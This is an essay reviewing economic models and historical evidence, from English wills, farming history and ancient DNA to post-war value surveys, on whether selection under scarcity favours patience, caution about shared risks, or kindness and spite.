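Two family lines may raise equally many children, one because it loves babies and the other because it wants descendants. Both still have to decide how much grain to keep as seed, whether to risk the farm on a new crop, and whether to help the neighbours. Economists have used models to try to work out which choices selection would favour. Robin Hanson's 1997 forecast of very patient, risk-averse descendants relied on two of these models, and he credited one of them with another author's results.

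### Saving for later generations

Hansson and Stuart (1990), in *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, modelled a population whose size adjusts to its resources. In the long run, everyone in the model has the preferences that give the highest biological fitness, and the population is as large as the environment can sustain. These people follow the golden rule of saving, which means they save the share of output that allows the highest lasting consumption per head. They act as if they were adding up well-being per head across all generations, giving each generation equal weight.

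Suppose a valley's harvest rises with the cube root of its stock of terraces and ditches, and a fixed fraction of that stock wears out each year. Villagers who put only a tenth of the harvest into upkeep end up with few terraces and small harvests. Villagers who put in 60% have large harvests but eat little of them. The amount left to eat is greatest when they put in a third. If everyone eats a subsistence ration, a valley that saves a third feeds 35% more people than one that saves a tenth, and 24% more than one that saves 60%. Selection here therefore favours saving about a third, rather than much less or much more, but only if the savers' own descendants eat the extra food. If strangers could move in and share the harvest, savers would be no better placed than Hanson's bridge-builders.

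Giving every generation equal weight implies a positive interest rate when the population is growing. If a family doubles in each generation, a sack of grain must become two sacks for the children to have as much each as their parents had. Collins (2013) reports in *Natural selection and saving* that Hansson and Stuart therefore expected the discount rate, the rate at which people mark down future benefits, to match long-run population growth. The predicted rate is thus zero in a population that has stopped growing. Hansson and Stuart used European population growth since 1500 to estimate a rate between zero and a few per cent a year. Collins points out that this range assumes preferences can evolve fast enough to reflect quite recent growth, and that rich Western countries save much less than the golden rule requires.

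Hansson and Stuart also expected harsh environments to favour people who work and save more, which would leave those places with few inhabitants and a lot of capital per head. Collins notes that this seems inconsistent with the usual Malthusian account, in which high productivity leads to a dense population. He suggests that both might be true if preferences formed when the first settlers arrived and changed little as the population grew.

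### Why a child might count for half

Hanson credited Hansson and Stuart with finding that people should discount the future by a factor of two per generation, and that young men should discount it more heavily than children or older men. Those results match a 1994 article by the anthropologist Alan Rogers, *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*. Rogers explains that Hansson and Stuart assumed children to be genetically identical to their parents. They also compared generations only with each other, so their model could not show how patience varies with age.

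Rogers imagines a gene that leads a mother to give up a little of her own chance of survival so that her daughter will have a better chance one generation later, at the same age. If the gene is rare, the daughter carries it with probability one half. In a population of constant size, the gene therefore breaks even when the daughter gains twice what the mother loses. If the population grows at a yearly rate *ρ*, one extra survivor makes up a smaller share of it by the time the daughter benefits. With a generation of *T* years, the gene breaks even when

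benefit / cost = 2*e*^(*ρT*).

Once selection has done its work, people should be indifferent to trades that leave their fitness unchanged. A unit lent at interest rate *i* becomes *e*^(*iT*) after a generation, and setting this equal to the ratio above gives

*i* = (ln 2)/*T* + *ρ*.

Rogers sets *ρ* close to zero because the human population hardly grew until the last few centuries. In Taiwan in 1906, the average mother was 28.9 when she gave birth, which gives an interest rate of 2.4% a year. Rogers rounds the general result to about 2%. Income does not appear in the formula. The factor of two comes entirely from sexual reproduction, which is why Hanson expected descendants who copy themselves to be more patient.

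The 2% figure applies to delays of fifty years or more. For shorter delays, Rogers calculated discount rates from birth and death records, which vary greatly with age. A woman of 20 should value a benefit that will arrive when she is 40 at about 53% of what it would be worth today, and she should discount the next five years at almost 6% a year. She will have most of her children in those early years, so staying alive now does more for her genes than staying alive at 40. Rogers thinks this may help explain why crime rates are high among young adults, though other explanations are easy to find.

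In Rogers's model, life expectancy has little effect on how impatient people evolve to be. Discount rates hardly differed between a life expectancy of about 20 years and one of about 80, because two effects almost cancel. Where life is short, a woman is less likely to survive to enjoy a delayed benefit. But a population with many deaths can keep up its numbers only if it also has many births, so a woman who does survive will have more children afterwards.

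Robson, Szentes and Iantchev (2012) argue in *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference* that Rogers's trade cannot be best for mothers of every age. A 25-year-old mother investing for her newborn's twenty-fifth year should require a return of 2.8% a year, but a 30-year-old investing for her newborn's thirtieth year should require only 2.3%, and no single interest rate can match both. They also object that his measure of a person's future contribution to the gene pool works only if all newborns have the same prospects, which is untrue when some parents give their children more than others do.

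In their own model, a parent divides resources between her own survival and that of her newborns. Because she reproduces sexually, she gives a newborn's survival only half weight and keeps more for herself. As a result, adults live longer and more infants die. Adults who expect to live longer have more reason to plan ahead, so sex may make them more patient. If this is right, descendants who gave up sex could become less patient than we are, the opposite of what Hanson argues.

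### Births, deaths and patience

Robson and colleagues introduce their model with a simpler example that leaves out both sex and gifts to children. An individual has resources *R* to divide between two ages. She spends *x* at age one and has *u*(*x*) offspring, then survives with probability *p* to age two, when she spends the rest and has *u*(*R* − *x*) more. Extra resources always bring extra offspring, but fewer and fewer of them. If *n*(*t*) is the number of one-year-olds at time *t*, then

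*n*(*t* + 1) = *u*(*x*) *n*(*t*) + *p* *u*(*R* − *x*) *n*(*t* − 1).

Eventually such a population multiplies by the same factor *λ* in every period, and the type with the largest *λ* takes over. Its members divide their resources so as to maximise

*u*(*x*) + (*p*/*λ*) *u*(*R* − *x*).

They therefore value a later offspring at only *p*/*λ* of an early one. This amounts to a yearly discount rate equal to the death rate plus the population growth rate. The death rate is included because the parent may not live to have the later child, and the growth rate because an early child may already have children of its own by then.

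If 2% of people die each year and the population is stationary, the discount rate is 2%, and a benefit 25 years away is worth 61% of the same benefit today. If the population grows by 3% a year, the discount rate is 5% and the benefit is worth only 29%. So selection favours more patience in a stationary population, if the death rate is still 2%.

In a Malthusian condition they may not. The growth rate is the birth rate minus the death rate, so if everyone faces the same risk of death, the discount rate equals the birth rate.

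| Population | Births per year | Deaths per year | Growth | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing | 5% | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| Stationary because births fell | 2% | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| Stationary because deaths rose | 5% | 5% | 0% | 5% |

Malthus expected scarcity to make poor people marry later and to increase deaths among them. In this model, late marriage favours patience but famine does not. Two societies at subsistence could therefore select for quite different degrees of patience.

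The model also seems to predict more patience than people have. The human population barely grew during most of prehistory, and Robson and colleagues cite hunter-gatherer death rates of about 1% a year at age ten and 4% at age sixty. Yet Collins, in *Evolution of time preference by natural selection*, says measured discount rates are typically above 10% a year. Such high rates often come from experiments, and Robson and Robalino doubt that they apply outside the laboratory. They think a rate of about 5% would fit most other evidence.

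Disasters might account for the remaining difference. *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty* (Robson and Samuelson, 2009) shows that when whole populations share risks to survival, selection favours a discount rate higher than the population's growth rate plus its death rate. Robson and Robalino illustrate this with birth rates based on those of the Ache, hunter-gatherers in Paraguay. If women had a 15% chance of bearing a daughter in each year from age 15 to 45, and nobody died before 45, the population would grow by about 5.5% a year. Ordinary deaths of 2% a year would not stop that growth, but a catastrophe with a 1% chance of striking each year would stop it in the long run if only 3% of people survived. Selection would then favour a discount rate of about 5.5%, even though the catastrophe raises a person's own risk of dying by only about one percentage point a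 year.

Robson and Robalino cite genetic evidence that such a catastrophe reduced our ancestors' population from about 100,000 to about 1,000 somewhat less than a million years ago. The evidence does not fit the model very well, because the population then stayed near 1,000 for about 100,000 years, whereas the model assumes that each year's luck is independent of the last.

Robson and Robalino show that if conditions change rarely and people can recognise the change, a lineage that adjusts its patience will outgrow one whose patience is fixed. People who became richer or safer might then become more patient within their lifetimes, without any new selection.

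### Risks that everyone shares

Suppose a crop leaves each parent with an average of 1.5 surviving children in a good generation and 0.5 in a bad one, and that good and bad are equally likely. If every family has its own luck, the average is one child per parent, so the population stays the same size. If all families have the same luck, one good and one bad generation together multiply the population by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so it shrinks by about 13% per generation on average. Selection should therefore make people more wary of a risk they share with everyone than of an equally large private one.

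Poverty does not cause the difference. If every number tripled, both populations would grow, but the one with shared luck would still shrink by 13% per generation relative to the other.

This result depends on how people reproduce. Robson and Robalino describe a rival model in which births happen continuously and birth and death rates are the same at all ages. Only the average growth rate then matters in the long run, so shared risks are no worse than private ones. The difference usually returns when fertility or mortality depends on age, as it does in humans. *On the biological foundation of risk preferences* distinguishes two kinds of shared risk: environmental changes that alter birth and death rates, and natural disasters that cut the population all at once. In its model, each kind has its own term in the utility function that selection favours.

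Robalino also tested the prediction in an experiment with the economist Ryan Oprea. Participants could stack up to fifty boxes and earned money for each one, but got nothing if a laser fired at a random height hit their stack. Someone indifferent to risk would stack 25. Participants stacked 19.5 on average when they played alone, and slightly fewer when the same laser threatened the stacks of thirty other people. This increase in caution was about as large as the usual difference between men and women. It disappeared when bad luck for the others meant good luck for the participant. The results fit the theory, but a small effect in a box-stacking game is rather indirect evidence about how selection affected attitudes towards famine.

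Private risks matter less to a lineage than risks its members share. Selection should make people indifferent to private gambles over the *number* of offspring, but averse to gambles over food or money where each extra unit adds fewer offspring than the last. The exception arises when having offspring depends on reaching a threshold. Collins, Baer and Weber (2016), in *Evolutionary Biology in Economics*, describe a model in which a man can attract a partner only if his income is high enough. If he needs ten sacks of grain and has eight, it makes sense to bet two sacks on a coin toss, because he has little to lose and winning may let him marry. If he has eleven, losing the same bet could leave him unable to marry. Poverty may therefore make people reckless or cautious, depending on how close they are to a threshold, without changing their underlying aim.

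### Patience and accuracy in markets

Selection can also act on wealth. A trader whose share of wealth grows gains influence over what the economy produces, whether or not the trader has children. Lawrence Blume and David Easley found in a 1992 paper, which Hanson summarised in his e-mail, that selection favours investors who are as patient as possible, whose beliefs are closest to the truth, and who get the same satisfaction from each doubling of wealth, a preference called logarithmic utility.

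In later papers, they dropped the last condition for complete markets, where people can trade claims on every possible event, such as rain in Kyoto on a given day. *Evolution of Beliefs and Preferences* (Hanson 2003) reproduces the abstract of one of these papers. In complete markets, a trader's long-run survival depends only on the trader's beliefs and discount factor, the weight given to the next period relative to this one.

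Norman (2020), in *Market Selection with an Endogenous State*, restates the model for traders with logarithmic utility. Let *β* be a trader's discount factor and *P* the probability that the trader's beliefs gave in advance to everything that has happened up to period *t*. Norman's conditions imply that the consumption of traders *j* and *i* satisfies

*c*ⱼ / *c*ᵢ = *K* × (*β*ⱼ/*β*ᵢ)^*t* × (*P*ⱼ/*P*ᵢ),

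where *K* is a constant that depends on how rich they were at the start.

If two traders have the same beliefs but discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, the less patient one consumes more early on and saves less, so that trader's wealth falls by about 1% per period relative to the other's. That relative wealth halves in about 68 periods and is down to about a thousandth of its starting value after 680.

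Patience can make up for some bad judgement. Suppose the traders bet on a fair coin in every period, and the impatient one knows it is fair. The patient one can believe it lands heads 57% of the time and still roughly keep pace, but if she believes the figure is 60%, she eventually loses nearly everything.

The formula does not include what people like to consume. If two traders save equally and forecast equally well, neither grows richer relative to the other, even if one spends his money on racehorses and the other on church roofs. Market selection could therefore make everyone patient and well informed while leaving their tastes and ideals as varied as before.

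This result is about shares of wealth, while the household model, where spending on churches leaves a family with fewer successors, is about numbers of descendants. That is why the two seem to contradict each other. In Blume and Easley's model all consumption uses up wealth, and raising children counts as consumption just as mending a roof does. A family that restores churches could therefore keep its share of the world's wealth while its numbers dwindle, and a family with many children could come to make up most of the population while each heir gets less.

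Overall growth can keep the losing trader's consumption rising while his share shrinks towards zero, as with the idealists in the household model. If the economy has stopped growing, his consumption also falls towards zero, and a real person would starve long before it got there. The model has no minimum level of consumption needed to survive, and its traders live for ever. Applying it to families means assuming that heirs inherit their parents' patience along with their money.

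According to the abstract that Hanson reproduces, these results may fail when markets are incomplete, and tastes can then affect who survives. For example, a farmer who wrongly expects a drought every year would waste money on insurance if she could buy it, and fall behind neighbours with better judgement. If nobody sells insurance, she may store more grain instead and end up richer than they are. Norman lists several studies in which traders with mistaken beliefs survive in incomplete markets. Actual markets are far from complete, particularly for the poor, who usually cannot borrow against future wages or insure against a bad harvest.

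Norman adds that the truth may depend on what people believe. In his example, two equally rich traders disagree about which of two outcomes is more likely. The outcome favoured by the average belief, weighted by wealth, then happens 60% of the time. The trader who profits from the first result has more weight in the average, which makes his view more likely to come true, and on average he goes on to dominate. Selection still rewards accuracy, but early luck largely decides whose beliefs become accurate.

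### Kindness and spite

Economists use the indirect evolutionary approach to study whether people who give up resources to help others must lose out to people who don't. In these models, people act on their preferences, which may include kindness or spite, but the preferences spread according to their material results, such as food or surviving children. Any enjoyment a kind person gets from helping does not itself make kindness spread.

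Suppose two neighbours dig a drainage ditch, and each one's work makes the other's more useful. A neighbour who puts in effort *x* while the other puts in *y* gets a payoff of *x* + *xy* − *x*². Two selfish neighbours each put in 1 and get 1. Now suppose one neighbour gives the other's payoff 60% as much weight as her own, and the other is selfish but knows this about her. She puts in 1.5, which makes his work more worthwhile, so he puts in 1.25. She gets 1.125 and he gets 1.56. But as long as kind people are rare, most selfish people meet only each other and get 1, so kind people do better on average and kindness spreads.

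Kindness spreads because her partner can see it. If he thought she was selfish, he would put in only 1. She would still put in 1.3 but get 0.91, and kindness would die out.

The same process can favour spite. Two people fish in one lake, and each catches *x*(1 − *x* − *y*), where *x* is his own effort and *y* is the other's. Two selfish fishers each choose an effort of 1/3. A fisher who is known to dislike the other's success as much as he likes his own chooses 1/2, and his selfish rival cuts back to 1/4. The spiteful fisher then catches an eighth more than he would if both were selfish.

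The exact numbers matter little. A selfish person already chooses the effort that is best for her given what the other does, so a slightly different effort hardly lowers her payoff, as a small step at the top of a hill barely changes your height. If her partner sees her preferences and changes his behaviour in response, she can gain much more than she loses. So when people can see and respond to each other's preferences, pure selfishness is rarely the most successful preference. Whether kindness or spite does better depends on whether more effort by one person leads the other to put in more effort or less.

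Hidden kindness can also spread if similar people tend to meet. Suppose a fisher with a rare preference has a probability *σ* of sharing the lake with someone who has the same preference, perhaps because they are relatives. If everyone else chooses effort *y*, her expected catch from effort *x* is

(1 − *σ*) *x*(1 − *x* − *y*) + *σ* *x*(1 − 2*x*).

Selection favours people who behave as if they wanted to maximise this sum, even if no one knows what anyone else wants. The first part of the sum is ordinary self-interest. The second is what a fisher would catch if the other fisher did as she does, which resembles Immanuel Kant's test of whether one could want everybody to act in the same way. Raising *σ* from zero to one half lowers the effort fishers choose from the selfish level of 1/3 to 2/7, and everyone catches about 10% more.

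Alger, Weibull and Lehmann (2020) extend this kind of reasoning to people who live in groups. They find that these people act partly from self-interest, partly from a Kantian motive and partly from concern for how others in their group fare. The mix depends on each group's resource limits and on migration and conflict between groups.

Helping others has less evolutionary benefit when resources are limited. Suppose a full village has land for a hundred people, and its members share food to save ten children from starving. Ten others must then go without land, and they are as likely as the saved children to be relatives of the generous families. Sharing food has not increased the villagers' share of the next generation. It can do so if there is empty land nearby, if the young can move elsewhere, or if the village uses its extra members to seize a neighbour's fields. Collins and colleagues describe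 research on this last case, called "parochial altruism", which combines cooperation within a group with competition against other groups. They add that biologists can explain the same behaviour by counting its effects on relatives who carry the same genes, without treating groups as units of selection.

### What subsistence adds to these results

Of these models, only Hansson and Stuart's needs a population that presses on its resources. Under that pressure, better saving leads to a larger population. Rogers's factor of two depends on how closely children are related to their parents, and the model of births and deaths depends on population growth and mortality. In those two models, selection would favour the same patience in a rich country whose population had stopped growing as in a poor one with the same birth and death rates.

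Unequal growth in numbers or wealth is enough to select for greater caution about shared risks and, in markets, for patient and accurate traders. Subsistence isn't required, but it can make the consequences harsher, as it did for the idealists in the household model.

Subsistence could have a larger effect on regard for others, though not necessarily a harmful one. When land is full, sharing food with a neighbour may no longer increase a group's share of the next generation, but digging a ditch that raises everyone's harvest still might. The effect of scarcity on kindness therefore depends on whether people can produce more food by working together or can only divide and fight over what there is.

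## Whether Malthusian history selected for particular values

For most of recorded history, most people had little more than they needed to replace themselves. If subsistence selects for certain values, that selection should have left some trace in those centuries. A historian looking for it has to show that the past was Malthusian, that some kinds of people left more successors than others, and that those people held different values from the rest and passed them on.

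### How Malthusian the past was

If Malthus was right, a country with better land or ploughs should have had more people but not richer ones. Ashraf and Galor tested this in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (2011), using estimates for the years 1, 1000 and 1500. Their proxy for technology was the time since a country's inhabitants took up farming, because early farmers had a head start in writing, metalwork and transport.

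Across 147 countries in 1500, a 1% longer farming history was associated with about 1.1% more people per square kilometre, and 1% more productive land with about 0.6% more. Some other factor might have produced both early farming and dense populations. One way to guard against this is to predict when farming began in each country from the number of local wild plant and animal species that people could domesticate, which should affect population density in 1500 only through farming. With this method, the estimated effect of a 1% longer farming history rises to about 2.1%.

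Income figures for 1500 exist for only 31 of these countries. Among them, a 1% longer farming history went with 0.16% more income per head and 1.3% more people per square kilometre. The income effect is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the sample is too small to rule out a moderate one. The upper end of the margin of error is about 0.4%, which would mean that a country that had farmed for twice as long was about a third richer.

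In their model, values also help set the level of subsistence. Parents spend a fixed share of their income on children, and income settles at the cost of raising a child divided by that share. If a child costs 20 sacks of grain and parents spend a fifth of their income, income settles at 100 sacks. If they spend a quarter, it settles at 80. A family line that cares more about having children would outgrow the others and leave everyone poorer.

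Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, objects to the population data that Ashraf and Galor used. The figures come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who admitted that they had almost no evidence for Germany before the late Middle Ages. In about a third of the countries with figures for both the year 1 and the year 1000, the population exactly doubles between those dates. McEvedy and Jones often estimated a place's population from how many people they thought its economy could support. A study that finds dense populations where farming began early may therefore partly reflect their assumptions.

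Many of the countries are also not separate observations. The atlas often gives one population figure for a whole region, and Ashraf and Galor divided that figure among modern countries by assuming equal density. When Guinnane dropped these countries, the main result stayed statistically significant but its size changed greatly.

England has much better records, and they suggest a real but weak Malthusian trap. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, studied wages and population from 1250 to 1870. Plagues halved the population after 1300, but by 1630 both population and wages were back almost exactly where they had started. The recovery was slow because a doubling of real income raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade. Half the effect of a plague remained more than a century later, so real wages could stay well above their long-run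 level for several generations.

Even so, selection could have continued whether the country was rich or poor, because some families may have had more surviving children than their neighbours.

### Survival of the richest

The best-known evidence of such differences comes from English wills. In *Survival of the Richest*, Clark and Hamilton (2006) found in wills from 1585 to 1638 that the richest men left twice as many children as the poorest. In *Malthus and Darwin*, a chapter of *A Farewell to Alms*, Clark reports on 2,731 wills from 1580 to 1640. Men who left less than £25 typically had fewer than two surviving children, while those who left £1,000 or more had over four. A man needed about 2.07 children alive at his death to replace himself, because some would still die young.

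Clark checked whether poor fathers left some children out of their wills by comparing the numbers of sons and daughters named. Fathers were much more likely to omit daughters, who often had their share already as a dowry, so if omissions were common, the wills would name far more sons than daughters. They name 1.04 sons for every daughter, close to the 1.03 expected from death rates at the time.

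The economy was barely growing, so there were not enough large farms and workshops for all the children of the rich. Many had to take a lower social position than their fathers, with craftsmen's sons becoming labourers and merchants' sons becoming petty traders. Clark estimates that in Suffolk, men with more than £500 made up 7.9% of one generation, and their sons made up 13.1% of the next.

Clark concludes that middle-class values spread down through society in this way. The blog post *nothing succeeds like success* (2007) quotes a newspaper account of his argument that thrift, prudence and hard work became values for communities that had been "spendthrift, impulsive, violent and leisure loving". Clark cites the fall in interest rates between 1200 and 1800 as evidence that people had become more willing to save.

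### From wealth to values

Wills record what people owned and whom they left it to, but not how patient or hard-working they were. Clark found that a man's wealth predicted his number of surviving children much better than his literacy or social rank did. He thinks this is because the labels for rank were imprecise, since some husbandmen were richer than some yeomen. But the link between wealth and middle-class values is rather indirect, because a man could be rich because he was thrifty, lucky, or born to a rich father.

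Clark accepts that if economic success came from luck, or from traits that children do not inherit, survival of the richest would have had no long-run effect on what people were like. He offers two pieces of evidence that parents passed something on to their children. The children of the two richest groups had about 50% more children each than the children of the poorest, although the gap would have been close to 100% if they had fully inherited their parents' advantage. Among 72 pairs of fathers and sons who both left wills, rich fathers tended to have rich sons.

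Inherited wealth alone could explain both results. Clark estimates that a rich man's son typically ended up with about half his father's bequest, counting his bride's dowry. That would help him marry and feed a large family even if he was lazy and impatient. *Urbanization, Health and Income in Malthusian Europe* says the English pattern favoured "the culture, and perhaps even the genes" of people oriented towards economic success, but inherited land would produce much the same pattern in the wills without any differences in culture or genes.

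Some critics think there were too few generations for the process to work. Clark can reply that it began long before 1580. He infers from royal records of heirs that people who held land directly from the king had about 1.8 surviving sons each, when the national average was about one. The records start in 1250, about eighteen generations before 1800.

Whether eighteen generations are enough depends on how closely children resemble their parents. In an example with invented numbers, a man who is one standard deviation richer than average (richer than about 84% of his neighbours) leaves 25% more surviving children. Patience has a correlation of 0.3 with wealth, and children keep 30% of their parents' difference from average patience. Average patience then rises by 0.25 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.02 standard deviations, each generation. After eighteen generations, the average person is more patient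 than about two-thirds of the original population. If children keep only 5% of the difference, the average person ends up more patient than about 53% of the original population, which is too small a change to notice. Nobody measured the correlation between patience and wealth in medieval England, or how closely children resembled their parents in patience.

### Other reasons to save and work

Interest rates can fall without anyone becoming more patient, because lenders charge less when courts enforce debts and borrowers' property is less likely to be destroyed.

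Work habits are even harder to attribute to selection. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf, whose figures Bouscasse and colleagues use, estimate that the number of days each person worked dropped sharply after the Black Death, when wages rose. It had returned to its old level by the early seventeenth century, and then it rose far higher. Selection could not have made people so much less industrious within a generation or two. They more likely worked less because they could afford to, which makes this a case of constraint. Other estimates, including an earlier one by Clark, show much smaller changes.

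Institutions are the main rival explanation for England's economic growth, but the timing partly supports Clark. Bouscasse and colleagues find that productivity did not grow before 1600, and then grew by about 2% a decade until 1800. Growth therefore began almost a century before the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which gave Parliament more power over the Crown. But they list other possible causes, such as the Reformation, printing, the decline of feudalism and wider trade. Clark also has to explain why selection for thrift and hard work had no visible effect on productivity for three and a half centuries before it began to have a lasting effect.

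### Success outside England

The wills come from one country, but Clark cites similar patterns elsewhere. Higher-status villagers in Austria and southern Germany had more surviving children, as did Kenyan herders with more cattle. Among the Ache, the best hunters had 0.31 children a year at a mean age of 32, compared with 0.20 for the worst.

The people who left many descendants did so in very different ways. Clark also reports that among the Yanomamo of the Amazon forest, men over forty who had killed someone had seven children on average, compared with about four for men who had not. Clark notes that this comparison overstates the benefits of violence because it leaves out men who died trying to kill. But English aristocrats did much of their country's fighting and fared badly from it. Violence caused about a quarter of their deaths between 1330 and 1479, and from 1480 to 1679 they barely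 replaced themselves, despite their privileges.

Clark treats both societies as Malthusian, so scarcity alone cannot explain why violence led to more children in one and not the other. He thinks economic success led to more children in settled farming societies with secure property and safe inheritance. If he is right, institutions helped determine which traits selection favoured, so they are part of his explanation as well as a rival to it.

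Even within England the pattern varied. Londoners who left wills had 1.96 surviving children on average, below the replacement level, while those in the countryside had 2.92. A family that moved to London to make money could have dwindled there.

### Parents who invest in each child

Oded Galor and Omer Moav proposed a different route from scarcity to growth in *Natural Selection and the Origin of Economic Growth* (2002). In their model, some parents care more than others about how well equipped each child is, and children inherit this preference. At any given income, such parents have fewer children because they spend more on each one. But their children grow up to earn more, and in a poor society people who earn more can raise more children, so the preference spreads. As more people acquire skills, technology improves faster, which makes skills still more valuable.

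The advantage reverses once people are no longer poor. If an ordinary poor parent spends 80% of their working time earning their own keep, the remaining 20% is enough for two children, who take 10% each. A parent whose schooling lets them earn a quarter more needs only 64% for their keep, leaving 36%. Each of their children takes 15%, because teaching takes time, but they can still raise 2.4.

If all wages now rise fivefold, earning one's keep takes little time, and family size is limited instead by how much of their time people want to give to children, say 40%. The ordinary parent then has four children and the investing parent has 2.7, so selection works against the investing parent's preference, which scarcity had favoured. If growth reverses selection in this way, values that spread under scarcity need not last once scarcity ends.

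The theory assumes that parents must choose between more children and better-equipped ones. *The Child Quality-Quantity Tradeoff, England, 1780-1880* (Clark and Cummins, 2016) found little evidence of that choice. Couples at the time did not control their fertility, so family size varied greatly by chance. Children from large families inherited less wealth than children from small ones, but they had about as much education, reached similar occupations and lived about as long. This is a serious problem for theories in which smaller families produce more skilled children, but it is less decisive against Galor and Moav's account of earlier centuries, because growth was already under way by 1780 and the study did not measure how much parents wanted to invest.

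### Harvests and patience

Planting means giving up food now for more food later, so patience is more rewarding where harvests are large. In *The Agricultural Origins of Time Preference* (2016), Galor and Ömer Özak asked whether these regional differences in reward are still reflected in people's values. They estimated how many calories each region's land could yield from the crops available there before 1500, and how long those crops took to grow. They compared these estimates with modern measures of long-term orientation, which is roughly how much people value saving and planning ahead. People whose ancestors lived on high-yielding land tended to score higher.

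Patient people might have moved to the best land, in which case the land did not make them patient. Galor and Özak addressed this possibility using the exchange of crops between the Old World and the Americas after 1500. Maize and potatoes, for example, raised potential yields in some parts of the Old World much more than in others, and the people already living there could not have chosen their homes with those crops in mind. Galor and Özak also studied children of migrants who grew up in the same country but had ancestors from different places, so local soil and laws could not explain the differences between them.

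The evidence from migrants shows that people can carry patience from one country to another, but not how they acquired it. Patient farmers may have raised more children, or people may have learned patience from good harvests and taught it to their children. Galor and Özak attribute the effect to a combination of selection, adaptation and learning.

Learning could preserve such a difference for a long time. *On the Dynamics of Human Behavior* (Nunn 2022) describes a model in which some people work out for themselves what suits current conditions, while others copy a randomly chosen member of the previous generation. Suppose conditions change once, and let *x* be the share of people who copy. After *t* generations, a fraction *x*^*t* of the population still follows the old practice. If four people in five copy, about a third still follow it after five generations, even if everyone has the same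 number of children. A trait can therefore survive in migrants' grandchildren without selection.

### Genealogies and ancient DNA

Family trees don't cleanly separate genetic inheritance from upbringing. In *The Inheritance of Social Status* (2023), Clark followed more than 400,000 English people who lived between 1600 and 2022. Relatives resembled each other less in status the more distantly they were related, much as a simple genetic model predicts if it assumes that people married partners very like themselves. But families also pass on money, connections and habits, and more distant relatives share less of these too. High status is also different from patience, so evidence that status is inherited doesn't show that patience is.

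Ancient DNA lets researchers look for genetic change directly. In the 2024 preprint *Pervasive Findings of Directional Selection*, Ali Akbari, David Reich and colleagues compared DNA from living people with DNA from more than 8,000 people who had lived in western Eurasia over the past 14,000 years. They found that selection seemed to have favoured variants now associated with more schooling and higher household income. They cautioned that these are traits of modern industrial societies, so it is unclear what the variants did for Bronze Age herders.

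The biggest difficulty is population structure, meaning differences in ancestry between groups. Farmers from Anatolia and later herders from the steppe replaced or mixed with much of Europe's earlier population. A variant that was common among the newcomers would have spread when they arrived, whether or not it helped the people who carried it. Akbari and colleagues adjusted for ancestry, but small errors can add up when researchers combine thousands of variants into one score.

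Population structure can also distort the modern studies that link variants to schooling. If a prosperous region has good schools and its people happen to share a harmless variant, the variant will appear to improve schooling. The 14,000-year window is also very long for testing a claim about medieval England, because a trend over the whole period might have ended long before the Suffolk wills.

### Patience, kin and tradition

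Selection may have favoured patience in Malthusian England, but this is unproven. Even if it did, that would not show that scarcity favours general or flexible values, because patience can serve different goals, such as saving for more land or for a church tower.

Hanson predicts that selection will eventually produce an abstract wish for descendants, and the behaviour recorded in English wills looks a little like the result of such a wish. The men who wrote them took great care that their property should go to their own children, or failing that to nephews, nieces and cousins. Some forbade their widows to remarry, for fear that another man's children would benefit. Bequests to the poor were typically less than 0.5% of the estate, even though the period was strongly religious. But a man who loved his children would write the same will, and so would one who was following custom. We also cannot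 tell from the wills whether such concern had grown stronger over the centuries.

As for flexibility, slow change may have favoured the opposite. In Nunn's *History as evolution*, the same model shows when copying one's elders is worthwhile. The right choice brings a benefit *β* and the wrong one an equal loss, finding out which is right costs *κ*, and conditions are redrawn at random with probability *Δ* each generation. The share of people who copy settles at

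*x*\* = (*κ* − *Δβ*) / [*κ*(1 − *Δ*)]

as long as *Δ* is below *κ*/*β*, and at zero otherwise. If finding out costs a fifth of what the right choice is worth, 79% of people copy when *Δ* is 5%, 29% when it is 15%, and nobody when it is 20% or more. Income is not in the formula. If poverty halves both the benefit and the cost, the share of copiers stays the same.

Copying can work well even when nobody understands why. Cooks in much of Latin America boiled maize with limestone or ash without knowing that this prevents pellagra, a disease caused by a lack of niacin. A cook who dropped the custom to save time would have put her family at risk.

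Nunn and Paola Giuliano tested the model's prediction about stability with records of past climates. Groups whose ancestors' climate was stable from one generation to the next now say that tradition matters more to them, and have kept more of their customs. The pattern also appears among descendants of immigrants to the United States. A farming village at subsistence could have had a stable or a variable climate, so we could not tell from its poverty alone whether its people kept their customs or readily gave them up.

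## Whether people raised in scarcity hold different values

We can't survey Suffolk farmers from 1600 about what they wanted from life, but since 1970 survey teams have asked people in rich and poor countries that kind of question. Some of these people grew up hungry, and others never missed a meal. Their answers provide little evidence about selection, which usually needs many generations, but a good deal about learning, which can change a population's values within one or two.

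### Growing up secure

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart suggested in *The Silent Revolution in Europe* (1971) that prosperity was changing the basic priorities of young Europeans. His scarcity hypothesis is that people prioritise what they need most urgently, so those who lack food or safety put these first, and those who have both care more about belonging, esteem and self-expression. His socialisation hypothesis is that people's basic values mostly form before adulthood and change little afterwards.

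The scarcity hypothesis alone could describe a constraint, as when a thirsty person puts water before music. The socialisation hypothesis makes the theory one about learning, because it predicts that people who grew up poor will keep the priorities of the poor after they become rich.

*Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006* (Inglehart, 2008) describes surveys from 1970 in which interviewers in six West European countries asked people to choose the most important of several goals. Goals such as fighting rising prices and keeping order counted as "materialist", and goals such as protecting free speech and giving people more say in government counted as "post-materialist". Materialists outnumbered post-materialists by more than twelve to one among people aged 65 or over, but post-materialists were slightly more numerous among those under 25.

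To test whether the young became more materialist as they aged, Inglehart followed the same birth cohorts through repeated surveys until 2006. All of them became more materialist in bad times, particularly when inflation was high, but this shift reversed afterwards. Most cohorts ended the period slightly more post-materialist than they began. Meanwhile, the oldest people died and younger ones replaced them. Across the six countries, materialists outnumbered post-materialists by four to one in the early 1970s, but by 2006 post-materialists were slightly more numerous. In the United States, a three-to-one majority of materialists became a two-to-one majority of post-materialists.

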